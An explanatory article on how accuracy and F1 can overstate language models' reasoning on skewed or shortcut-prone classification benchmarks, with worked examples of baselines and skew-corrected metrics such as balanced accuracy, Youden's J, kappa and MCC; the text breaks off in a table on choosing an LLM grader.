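# How accuracy and F1 can overstate reasoning ability on classification benchmarks with skewed or shortcut-prone data

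## What a score on a classification benchmark measures

A classification benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with one correct label from a short list. A system picks a label for each item, and researchers compare its labels with the correct ones and summarise the result as a number. Some benchmarks test fairly simple sorting, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Others are meant to test reasoning, such as judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises or whether one event caused another. Most systems tested now are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language.

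A score on a classification benchmark is usually accuracy, the share of all items that the system labelled correctly, or F1, which combines two measures of how well the system handles one chosen label. A system that does no reasoning can score high on either, so a high score is not reliable evidence that a system can reason, although readers often treat it as such.

### From answers to scores

Take an invented item:

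> Every nurse on the ward speaks Portuguese. Ana is a nurse on the ward. Does it follow that Ana speaks Portuguese?

The correct label is "yes". If the first sentence began with "Some nurses" instead, the correct label would be "no", since Ana might not be one of them. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items of this kind, and the correct label is "yes" for 300 and "no" for 700. The tester chooses one label as the positive class, the label for which precision, recall and F1 are computed. Here it is "yes", but the tester could have chosen "no". The prevalence, p, is the share of items whose correct label is the positive class, so here p = 0.3.

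A model answers all 1,000 items, and the tester sorts its answers into four cells:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label is "yes" | 240 true positives (TP) | 60 false negatives (FN) | 300 |
| Correct label is "no" | 160 false positives (FP) | 540 true negatives (TN) | 700 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

This table is a confusion matrix. It counts the errors of each type but doesn't show which 160 arguments the model wrongly accepted. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) points out that reducing a confusion matrix to a single score always loses information, so no metric can be perfect.

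Accuracy is the sum of the two correct cells divided by the number of items:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) = (240 + 540) / 1,000 = 0.78

Precision and recall both concern the positive class. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" items that the model found:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 240 / 400 = 0.60

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 240 / 300 = 0.80

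A model can usually buy one at the expense of the other. If it answers "yes" only when it is nearly certain, its precision goes up and its recall goes down. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is the same as a simple ratio of counts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 480 / 700 = 0.686

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average does. If a model has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is 0.18.

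The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, so the model's 540 correct "no" answers do not count toward its score. F1 therefore changes when the two classes are swapped, as Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024) note in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*. With "no" as the positive class, precision is 540/600 = 0.90, recall is 540/700 = 0.771, and F1 is 1,080/1,300 = 0.831. This F1 is about 15 points higher for the same answers, while accuracy is 0.78 in both cases.

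Researchers who do not want to pick a positive class, or who have more than two labels, average over the classes instead. Three averages are in use:

- Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all classes: (0.686 + 0.831) / 2 = 0.758.
- Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the items: 0.3 × 0.686 + 0.7 × 0.831 = 0.787.
- Micro F1 first adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and then applies the F1 formula to the totals: 2 × 780 / (2 × 780 + 220 + 220) = 0.78.

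Micro F1 equals accuracy when each item has exactly one correct label and the model gives exactly one. Every mistake is then a false positive for the label the model chose and a false negative for the correct label. The totals of false positives and false negatives are therefore equal, so micro precision and micro recall both equal the share of correct answers. Opitz proves this for any number of classes. The equality fails if items can carry several labels, or if the tester leaves a class out of the totals.

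Weighted F1 can rise when a model misclassifies an additional item, as Opitz also proves, because the item adds to the weight of its own class, which may have a high F1. Some papers use the name macro F1 for a different formula. They average precision and recall over the classes first and then take the harmonic mean, which gives 0.767 in the example instead of 0.758. The difference can be as large as 0.5. In one competition, a team trained and validated its model without knowing that the organisers were using the other formula. Below, macro F1 always means the average of the class F1 scores.

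Real models also give replies that fit neither column of the matrix. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on yes/no inference questions. DeepSeek-R1:7B had the lowest accuracy, 20.2%, and 61.5% of its replies were categorized as "uncertain". Much of that low score comes from missing answers, but accuracy alone does not show this.

### What "reasoning" means as a measurable claim

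*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) follows the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in defining reasoning as the manipulation of symbols to get from premises to conclusions. This definition describes a process, but a list of 1,000 labels doesn't show how a model arrived at them. Testers therefore need a version of the claim that a model reasons which its behaviour can confirm or refute.

Here, a model counts as reasoning on a task if its labels follow from the features that make an answer correct. Its labels should then stay the same when a change to an item leaves the correct answer alone, and change when the correct answer changes. In the item about the ward, a tester can rename Ana, swap the two premises or replace Portuguese with chess, and the answer should stay "yes". If the tester changes "every nurse" to "some nurses", the answer should become "no".

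Recent work focuses mostly on stability. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes reasoning as approximate invariance: a model's output should stay nearly the same under any transformation of the input that preserves its logic. It defines separate quantities for how far irrelevant changes move the output and how far the model departs from a given rule of inference, so reasoning is a matter of degree. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sets out a plan for testing stability with six families of meaning-preserving changes, including paraphrase, altered layout and added background text. But stability is not sufficient for reasoning, because a rule that always answers "yes" is perfectly stable under every rewording. Only items edited so that the correct answer changes can reveal this failure.

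This notion of reasoning is modest because it does not require the model to work as a person does or to write out its steps. A large enough table of memorised answers would also satisfy it, at least until a tester found a variation that the table lacked. But it applies to any system that gives labels, and tests can show that a system does not meet it.

In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about an ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks and separates the phenomenon, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A designer can get the task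 and metric right and still have weak grounds for claims about the phenomenon. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. Most included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts.

### Right answers and how a model reaches them

Accuracy and F1 count correct labels but do not show how the model arrived at them, which is often what matters for a claim about reasoning. *A2RBench* (2026) gives a simple illustration. A model sees some examples of a hidden rule and then receives the input [5, 6], for which the correct output is [10, 12]. It may have inferred the intended rule, "double each element", or a needlessly specific one, "multiply the first element by 2, then the second by 2", or it may have fitted a complicated polynomial to the examples. All three give [10, 12] and earn full marks,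 but only the intended rule generalises properly.

How often this happens depends on the task. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that models stated for abstract grid puzzles. When the puzzles were given as text, about 30% of the models' correct rules were not the ones the puzzles were meant to test. For one group of puzzles, the share was 71%. The models had to find a transformation rather than choose a label, so these were not classification items. A yes/no item probably makes it easier to be right for the wrong reasons, because random guessing gets it right half the time.

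Accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) edited the logical operators in reasoning problems without changing the correct label, and the accuracy of the larger model it tested stayed stable. Because accuracy did not capture the model's full behaviour, the study also measured a flip rate, the share of items on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose that after such an edit the model in the invented example loses 100 of its 780 correct answers and gains 100 others. Its accuracy is still 0.78, but its flip rate is 20%, which is hard to reconcile with the model working out its labels from the logic of the items.

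A model can get a high score without reasoning in two main ways. It can favour a label that is common in the test set, and in the extreme case it is a constant predictor, which gives every item the same label. It can also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not a reason why the label is correct. For example, premise length would be a shortcut if the "yes" items happened to have longer premises.

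In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, one of the 29 models, the very small Qwen3:0.6B, came close to always answering "yes". It was right 99.7% and 87.8% of the time in the two conditions where "yes" was correct, and 16.0% and 3.0% of the time in the two where "no" was correct. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, but that figure alone can't distinguish a model that says "yes" to nearly everything from one with a weak grasp of every condition.

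### How common the two scores are

*A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest historical count of the metrics used on benchmarks. It covers 2,298 benchmark datasets from Papers with Code, an online repository of machine-learning results, across all areas of the field, including computer vision. Accuracy was the most common metric, used on 38% of the datasets, followed by precision at 16% and the family of scores that includes F1 at 13%. Only one metric was reported for 77.2% of the datasets, and where accuracy was used, it was the only metric in 83.1% of cases. F1 appeared under 63 different names.

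Later counts use different samples and categories, so they can't be combined with that one to show a trend. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Among papers with two-label classifiers, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML (general machine learning), 61.3% at FAccT (fairness and accountability) and 33.6% at CHIL (health). F1 appeared in less than 25% at all three. F1 is more prominent in language research. Opitz found that macro F1 was the most common metric in 42 recent classification contests from SemEval, an annual language-technology event. Only 23.8% of the papers describing those contests gave a formula for their metric. The formula matters because different versions of F1 can score the same set of answers as low as 0.686 or as high as 0.831.

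The available counts for language-model benchmarks show how the benchmarks score each item, but not how they combine those scores. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching, and 40.7% used no other scoring method. When each item has one correct label, the average exact-match score is accuracy. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

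*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026), the newest and largest count, covers 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share of papers that scored against a reference answer or with a fixed metric fell from 72.6% to 59.6%, though this remained the most common method. The share that used a language model as judge rose from 25.8% to 40.3%. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model assigned the categories and nobody measured its error rate.

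## How skewed labels inflate accuracy and F1

The model in the invented test above had an accuracy of 0.78 on 300 "yes" items and 700 "no" items. A rule that answers "no" to every item has an accuracy of 0.70, which is a no-reasoning baseline, the best score a rule can reach without performing the task. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues call a score without this kind of reference point "basically meaningless" in *The Dutch Draw* (2022). They ask what an F1 of 0.8 on a test set means, which depends on how common each label is. On some test sets, an F1 of 0.8 requires no skill.

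### What constant predictors score

A constant predictor that always answers "yes" is right on every positive item and wrong on all the others, so its accuracy is p. One that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 1 − p. The baseline is the better of the two:

accuracy baseline = max(p, 1 − p)

Always predicting the most common label gives a baseline accuracy equal to that label's share of the data, however many labels there are. With two labels, this baseline is lowest, at 0.5, when both are equally common, and it rises as either one becomes more common.

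For F1 the direction of the skew matters. A rule that always answers "yes" finds every positive item, so its recall is 1. A share p of its answers is right, so its precision is p. This gives

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

A rule that always answers "no" finds no positive items and has an F1 of 0. The two baselines compare as follows:

| Prevalence (p) | Accuracy of the better constant predictor | F1 of always answering "yes" |
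|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Even with balanced labels (p = 0.5), always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67. This row is the easiest to misread because many readers will assume that chance level for F1 is 0.5, as it is for accuracy on a balanced set with two labels. They would then see an F1 of 0.67 as a modest success, 17 points above chance. When two thirds of the items are positive, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.8.

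In the invented example, the model's F1 with "yes" as the positive class was 0.686, well above the baseline of 0.46. Its F1 with "no" as the positive class was higher, at 0.831, but this is weaker evidence of skill because always answering "no" gives 0.824.

Skew also inflates the scores of models that have some ability. Suppose 90% of the items are positive, and a model can solve 20% of the items in each class and answers "yes" to the rest. It gets all the positive items and 20% of the negative ones right, so its accuracy is 0.92 and its F1 is 0.96. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the model can't solve 80% of the items.

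Trained classifiers sometimes fall below the baseline. Van de Bijl and colleagues ran five standard machine-learning methods with default settings on the medical records of 303 patients, of whom 139 had heart disease. Always predicting disease gives an F1 of 0.63 on these data. Two of the five, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, scored lower. The test set had only about 30 patients, so the result is weak evidence about the two methods in general. Still, a reader who saw only their F1 scores would not have suspected a problem.

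### Why answering "yes" maximises F1

A guesser doesn't have to be constant. Suppose that it picks a share q of the items at random and answers "yes" to those. On n items it gives qn positive answers, and on average a share p of them is right, so the expected number of true positives is pqn. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of positive answers plus the number of positive items, or qn + pn. Dividing twice the expected true positives by this sum gives the formula that van de Bijl and colleagues derive:

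expected F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

On a balanced set, a guesser that answers "yes" to a tenth of the items has an expected F1 of 0.17. Guessing by coin flip gets 0.50, and always answering "yes" gets 0.67. The expected accuracy is 0.50 in all three cases. Two models with no skill can thus differ by 50 points in F1 just because one answers "yes" more often.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that an uninformative classifier, one that gives every item the same score, maximises its expected F1 by labelling every item positive. This is true no matter how low the prevalence of positive items, as long as it is above zero.

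The proof is short. Let a be the number of positive items and c the number of items that the classifier labels positive. The only thing the classifier can choose is c, since all items look alike to it. On average a share p of its c picks is right, so it can expect cp true positives. The denominator of F1 is a + c, which does not depend on which items it picks. Hence

expected F1 = 2cp / (a + c)

Because a is fixed and greater than zero, c / (a + c) increases with c. The formula therefore reaches its maximum at c = n, where it reduces to 2p / (1 + p), the score of the constant predictor. This happens because a classifier that picks at random has an expected precision of p no matter how many items it picks, while its expected recall rises from nearly 0 to 1 as it picks more.

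*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no two-label classifier that ignores the input has a higher expected score than the best random or constant guesser of the kind just described. This holds for any measure that does not depend on the order of the items, but the proof does not extend to three or more labels. Reaching the accuracy baseline requires knowing which label is more common, while reaching the F1 baseline requires knowing only which label the tester calls positive.

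Maximising F1 also pushes classifiers that do have information towards "yes". Many classifiers give each item a probability of being positive and answer "yes" above some cut-off. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the items rated at 30% turn out to be positive. Lipton and colleagues show that, for a calibrated classifier, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the best F1 it can reach. To maximise F1, a classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 should therefore label as positive every item it rates at 40% or higher, even though items rated below 50% are more likely to be negative. The same rule applies to the uninformative classifier. If 10% of the items are positive, it rates every item at 10% and its best F1 is 0.18, so the cut-off is 9% and it labels every item as positive.

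Lipton and colleagues saw this behaviour in a practical system, a model they trained to tag biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms. Each term was a separate yes/no decision, and they set the cut-offs to maximise macro F1 over all terms. The model then attached several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. It had probably lost the rare words that would have identified the right articles, so it was uninformative for these terms, and tagging many articles maximised F1. The best F1 it could reach for "Platypus" was below 0.0005, which had no visible effect on an average over thousands of terms.

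The theorem is about expected F1, so a cut-off chosen by trial on a limited sample can differ from the theoretical optimum. In simulations with an uninformative model, Lipton and colleagues found that for very rare labels, the cut-off with the best F1 on the sample often marked only a few items as positive, even with a million items. When the constant predictor's score is close to zero, one lucky hit among a few picks can beat it. This kind of luck helps little on a balanced test or one where "yes" is the common answer.

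### When the labels swap roles

The same answers can get a high or low F1 depending on which class the tester treats as positive. On a test with 900 "yes" items and 100 "no" items, a rule that always answers "yes" has 900 true positives, 100 false positives and no false negatives if "yes" is the positive class, so its F1 is 1,800/1,900, or 0.95. If "no" is the positive class, the rule has no true positives, no false positives and 100 false negatives, so its F1 is 0. (Precision is undefined in this case, at 0/0, but F1 can still be calculated directly from the counts.)

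This happens because F1 leaves out true negatives. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out that their number can change by any amount without changing the score. If someone added 10,000 easy "no" items to the first invented test and the model got them all right, its F1 for "yes" would stay at 0.686 while its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.98. In this respect F1 is the safer score, because padding the test with easy negatives can't inflate it.

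F1 ignores true negatives, which makes sense for tasks where the system has to find a rare class. *F* (2020) lists several. In document search, the true negatives are the irrelevant documents the system correctly left out, and there may be millions of them. In fraud detection, they are the ordinary transactions that nobody flagged. In record linkage, which matches entries for the same person across databases, they are the many pairs that don't match.

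This justification does not apply well to most reasoning tests. Rejecting an invalid argument takes as much reasoning as accepting a valid one, and a model that accepts everything has failed at half the task. Lipton and colleagues object on similar grounds to using F1 to classify tumours as benign or malignant, where both types of error are serious. If a designer does use F1 on a skewed reasoning test, making the rarer label the positive class at least keeps the baseline low. When the positive class has a prevalence of 0.1, a model that always predicts it scores 0.18, so a good model can score much higher. At a prevalence of 0.9, the same strategy scores 0.95, which leaves only 0.05 between no skill and a perfect score.

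Averaging over both classes avoids the choice, but the averages differ greatly in what they conceal. For the rule that always answers "yes" on the 900/100 test, the scores are:

| Score | Always "yes" |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 |
| F1, "yes" as positive class | 0.95 |
| F1, "no" as positive class | 0 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.85 |
| Macro F1 | (0.95 + 0) / 2 = 0.47 |

Weighted F1 gives the common class most of the weight, so it is nearly as inflated as accuracy. Opitz finds that the baseline for weighted F1 can get arbitrarily close to 1 and sees no clear reason to prefer the metric to accuracy, which is at least easy to interpret.

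Macro F1 exposes the constant predictor here, but only if the reader knows what to compare its score of 0.47 with. Opitz shows that when each item has exactly one of k labels, a rule that ignores the input has an expected macro F1 of at most 1/k. It reaches this maximum by guessing labels at random in proportion to how often they occur. On the 900/100 test, randomly guessing "yes" 90% of the time gives an F1 of about 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no", for a macro F1 of 0.50. Its accuracy is only 0.82, lower than that of always answering "yes". The best rule that ignores the input is therefore different for accuracy and macro F1.

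The ceiling does not apply when items can carry several labels, as in the tagging of medical articles, because a system can then assign every label to every item. Lipton and colleagues give an example with two labels, one that applies to half of the items and one that applies to a tenth. Assigning both labels to every item gives an F1 of 0.67 on the common label and 0.18 on the rare one, an average of 0.42. Perfect answers on the rare label alone would raise the average to 0.84, while perfect answers on the common label alone would raise it only to 0.59. Macro F1 weights both labels equally, but a model gains far more from improving on the rare one because the common one starts from a higher baseline.

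### Models that lean towards one label

Few models give the same answer every time, but many favour one answer, and their scores then depend partly on how often that answer is right. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the test on which a very small model answered "yes" to nearly everything, found milder biases toward one answer in much larger models. With valid and invalid inferences weighted equally, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 82% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 57% of those whose answer was "yes". Only nine of the 29 models got more than half right on both kinds of question.

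The correct answers in this benchmark are reasonably balanced between "yes" and "no" because the researchers asked each question in a plain form ("Is it true that ...?") and a negated form ("Is it false that ...?"). But the kinds of question are skewed, since ten of the thirteen inference patterns are valid. The strongest models did worst on negated questions about invalid inferences, which are a small part of the test and so have little effect on overall accuracy. Opus 4.7 got 25% of these questions right and still had an overall accuracy of 75.6%. If the four combinations of valid or invalid and plain or negated had equal weight, its score would be 69.3%. For some models the difference is close to 9 points.

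These figures are less damning than they look, for two reasons. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where possible, so the scores measure immediate answers. Some of the negated questions are also ambiguous in ordinary English, since "Is it not correct that ...?" can sound like a request for agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 78.5% of the questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid" but on only 17.5% of the matching ones that used "not correct" or "not valid". Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the results, though, because even without the negated questions, only ten models did better than chance on their weaker answer.

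In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several mid-sized language models to reason in Greek. They tested them on, among other things, a Greek version of ProofWriter, a collection of logic exercises in which a model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The three classes have 891, 270 and 165 items, counted before the removal of 782 items that overlapped with the training data. Always giving the most common label, a habit a model can pick up by accident in training, is right on 891 of the 1,326 items, or 67%. That is twice the accuracy expected from guessing at random among three labels. Its weighted F1 would be 0.54 and its macro F1 0.27.

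For this reason, Kirouane and Petrocheilos report the average of the three class recalls, also called balanced accuracy, which is 33% for any model that always gives the same answer. All the models, including the original ones before any Greek training, labelled only about 14% to 16% of the false statements as false. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that accuracy on this test measures how well a model's answering tendencies match the label frequencies.

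They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the training data. Average class recall was 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0%. In one comparison, changing the seed cut recall for true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% and left recall for the other two classes unchanged, because the model answered "unknown" where it had answered "true" with the other seed. That drop in one class lowers the three-class average by about 22 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst runs. The worst run also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of all test items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so these formatting failures may account for some of the drop.

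The effect of this shift on plain accuracy would depend on the label counts. For the same change in the model's behaviour, accuracy would fall by 45 points if the true statements were the class with 891 items, but by 8 points if they were the class with 165.

A model's lean toward one label can also vary with difficulty. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether a set of invented grammar rules could produce a given string of symbols. For example, rules that produce one or more a's followed by a single b can produce "a a b" but not "b a". The test grammars had up to 500 rules of each type and the strings had up to 50 symbols, so a model had to combine many rules to be sure of an answer. As the strings got longer, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini answered "yes" more often, until at 50 symbols they almost always did. The larger GPT-4.1 mostly answered "no" at every length.

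On a test made up of long strings that were mostly valid, GPT-4.1-nano would have come out well ahead of GPT-4.1, and on one made up of mostly invalid strings the order would have been reversed. In fact, the benchmark has fewer valid strings than invalid ones, since some grammars cannot produce enough strings of every length. Petty and colleagues averaged over the two classes so that neither lean would pay. They reported macro F1 as well, and a comparison of the two scores is informative:

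| Model | Class-balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7% | 34.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8% | 30.9% |

When two classes are equally common, a model that handles both equally well has the same accuracy and macro F1, and a constant predictor has an accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of 33%. The two Gemma models are close to the constant predictor on both scores. The two scores for o3 are almost equal, so it seems to have favored neither class much overall. GPT-4.1-mini had higher balanced accuracy than o4-mini but slightly lower macro F1, because its errors were more concentrated in one class.

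These models date from spring 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the scores are of historical interest, but how the lean developed is still instructive. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 read the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models and sort it into attempts to apply the rules and appeals to superficial features such as the length of the string. On short strings the models often applied the rules. On longer ones they turned to guesswork, and the amount of reasoning they wrote levelled off at about a tenth of what the limits allowed, then shrank. In one case a model got full credit for correctly rejecting a string, even though its reason was that the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

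## Metrics that correct for skew, and when accuracy and F1 are enough

The model described earlier, which solves only 20% of the items in each class and answers "yes" to the rest, has an accuracy of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.96 on a test with 900 "yes" items and 100 "no" items. It scores much lower on balanced accuracy, Youden's J, Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). These metrics correct for skew in different ways, and researchers disagree about which to use.

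### Four metrics on one skewed test

The model gets all 900 "yes" items right, so TP = 900 and FN = 0. It gets 20 of the 100 "no" items right, so TN = 20 and FP = 80. Its true positive rate (TPR), another name for recall on the positive class, is 900/900 = 1. Its true negative rate (TNR), the recall on the negative class, is 20/100 = 0.2. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2 = (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.60

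Youden's J contains the same information on a scale where guessing scores 0:

J = TPR + TNR − 1 = 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.20

J is also the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (FPR), the share of negative items that the model labels positive. Because J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, the two always rank systems in the same order. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, explain J using the example of students who take a yes/no exam unprepared, copy some of the correct answers and guess the rest. J equals the share of answers they copied, regardless of how common "yes" is in the answer key or how often they guess "yes". Similarly, the model above solves 20% of the items and has a J of 0.20.

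Cohen's kappa starts from accuracy and subtracts the agreement expected by chance, that is, if the model gave the same number of "yes" answers but to items picked at random. The model answers "yes" to 98% of the items, so

chance = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.884

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884) = 0.31

MCC is the correlation between the predicted and the correct labels:

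MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] = 18,000 / 42,000 = 0.43

For a constant predictor, this formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, assign a score of 0, the limit they get by replacing the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a tiny number and shrinking it toward zero.

The table compares the model with a constant predictor, and also shows how the same model would score if both labels were equally common.

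| Score | Model, 900 "yes" and 100 "no" | Same model, 500 of each | Always "yes", 900 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1 for "yes" | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Macro F1 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0 |

Only balanced accuracy and J are the same in the first two columns. Kappa and MCC are correctly 0 for the constant predictor, but their scores for a model with some skill can rise or fall when the label mix changes.

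J's fixed zero point helps distinguish a weak model from a guesser with similar accuracy. Vickers and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 57.6% and its J was 0.147. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, a guesser that drew labels at random at their usual frequencies had an accuracy of 58.1% and a J of 0.012.

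### Five properties a metric can have

Opitz compares metrics by five properties:

- Monotonicity: a correct answer never lowers the score and an error never raises it.
- Class sensitivity: the effect of an answer on the score can depend on which class the item belongs to.
- Class decomposability: the score is an unweighted mean of one score per class.
- Prevalence invariance: the score stays the same if the classes change in size but the model's error rates within each class do not.
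- Chance correction: the number of classes alone fixes the highest score that a guesser can expect.

| Metric | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected (k classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Balanced accuracy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, every guesser gets 1/k |
| Macro F1 | yes | yes | yes | no | partly, guessers get at most 1/k |
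| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kappa | no | yes | no | no | yes, every guesser gets 0 |
| MCC | no | yes | no | no | yes, every guesser gets 0 |

Macro F1 is only partly corrected for chance because its value for a guesser depends on how the guesser guesses. Suppose a share pᵢ of the items belongs to class i, and the guesser picks that class with probability zᵢ. Its expected precision for the class is pᵢ and its expected recall is zᵢ, so

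expected macro F1 = (1/k) × Σ 2pᵢzᵢ / (pᵢ + zᵢ)

On the 900/100 test, guessing in proportion to the labels gets a macro F1 of 0.50, the maximum for guessing, while tossing a coin gets 0.40 and always answering "no" gets 0.09. Balanced accuracy is 0.50 for all three. A macro F1 of 0.45 on this test could therefore come from a system with no skill or from one with some skill that predicts the rare label too often.

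Kappa and MCC are not monotonic, so an extra mistake can improve the score. With two labels, this can happen only to a model that does worse than chance. It is a greater concern for tests with three or more labels.

Balanced accuracy has all five properties, but a high score doesn't mean a model handles all classes equally well. Opitz re-scored the 37 systems in a 2017 contest to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two joint winners by balanced accuracy had class recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%, averaging 68.1%. The fifth-placed system had recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, averaging 66.9%, and the highest accuracy of the leading systems. A designer who needs similar performance on every label might well prefer it. The geometric or harmonic mean of the recalls gives more weight to the weakest class, and the fifth-placed system beats both winners on the harmonic mean.

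### Choosing a model to grade other models

The case for balanced accuracy is especially clear when choosing a language model to grade other models' answers. Researchers often use such a grader to decide whether answers are correct or break a rule, then compare the models by the share of answers it flags. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) ask which metric is best for choosing the grader for these comparisons.

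Let x be the true share of a model's answers that break the rule. The grader flags a share TPR of those answers and, wrongly, a share FPR of the others. The share it reports is

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × x = FPR + J × x

For two models, FPR cancels out of the difference:

y₁ − y₂ = J × (x₁ − x₂)

The grader therefore shrinks every true difference to J times its size. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so its J is 0.6. If one model is right 70% of the time and another 80%, their measured shares will be 72% and 78%. A researcher who knows the grader's error rates can recover the true share by subtracting FPR from the measured share and dividing by J.

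Collot and colleagues compare two graders on 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% break a rule. The kappa and MCC values below follow from their counts.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found (of 83) | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms (among 917 harmless answers) | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.42 |
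| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

B scores higher on accuracy and both versions of F1, while A, which Collot and colleagues consider the right choice, scores higher on balanced accuracy. The metrics disagree because they weight missed violations differently. A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so B scores higher. Balanced accuracy divides each type of error by the size of its class, so on this test one miss counts as much as 11 false alarms, which puts A ahead.

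Even for comparing models, J overstates A's advantage. A true difference of 3 points between two models would appear as about 1.8 points with A and 1.5 with B. But A flags more answers, so the share it flags is noisier. With 1,000 answers per model and violation rates near 8.3%, the standard error of that share is about 1.3 points for A and 1.0 for B. The signal-to-noise ratio is almost the same for both graders. MCC is proportional to this ratio when the models being compared break the rule about as often as the answers used to test the grader, so the two graders have almost the same MCC.

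Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. Each grader had to rank five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%, and the best grader was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. The researchers checked how often each metric, computed on a separate set of labelled examples, would have picked the best grader.

| Metric used to choose | Best grader picked | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
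|---|---|---|
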